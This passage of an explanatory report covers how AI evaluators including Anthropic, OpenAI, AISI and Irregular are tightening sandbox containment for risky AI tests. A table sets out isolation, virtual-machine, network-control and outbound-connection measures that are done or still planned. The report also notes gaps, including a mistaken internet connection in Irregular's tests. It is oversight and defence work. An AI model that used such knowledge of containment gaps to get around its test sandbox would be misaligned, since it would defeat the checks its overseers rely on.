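OpenAI lists its new protections under "Changes made" but describes several as still in progress. The table separates finished work from plans, based mostly on what the testers reported in August.

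| Tester | In place | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests; new practices for outside tests of unreleased models | Repairs to other badly configured sandboxes; similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 outside evaluations |
| OpenAI | Compulsory virtual machines in research sandboxes; Artifactory removed from them | Tighter limits on outgoing connections across its clusters; hardening of the remaining shared services; continuous attack tests by its own models |
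| AISI | Detailed network controls in tests other than cyber ranges; a rule that staff must justify internet access | The same network controls in cyber ranges; extra checks on tasks |
| Irregular | Extra safeguards in the affected test environment | Repeated name checks; written records of each test's set-up; a white paper |

Some of the plans have probably moved forward since then, as AISI has resumed most of its evaluations and open internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests.

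No shared standard for containing dangerous tests appears to have existed by early December 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would bring together AI developers, national institutes and independent evaluators to strengthen common practices, but no agreed text seems to have followed. Irregular's white paper was still unpublished in early November. In September, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed five technical reports on subjects such as risk thresholds and outside assessments, but none had containment in its title.

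Evaluators have adopted shared tools faster than shared rules. AISI says other government institutions use its sandboxing software, and it has published an open guide to building systems for AI evaluations. But the software supports both open and closed networks, so two testers using it can take very different risks.

Anthropic's practices are the closest to a common set of rules, although they bind only the organisations that test its models. They could have a wider effect because Irregular and AISI test models from several developers. If a tester rebuilds its environment to satisfy Anthropic and then uses it to test other developers' models, those developers get the same protection. They would also share any remaining fault, as they did when Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by mistake.
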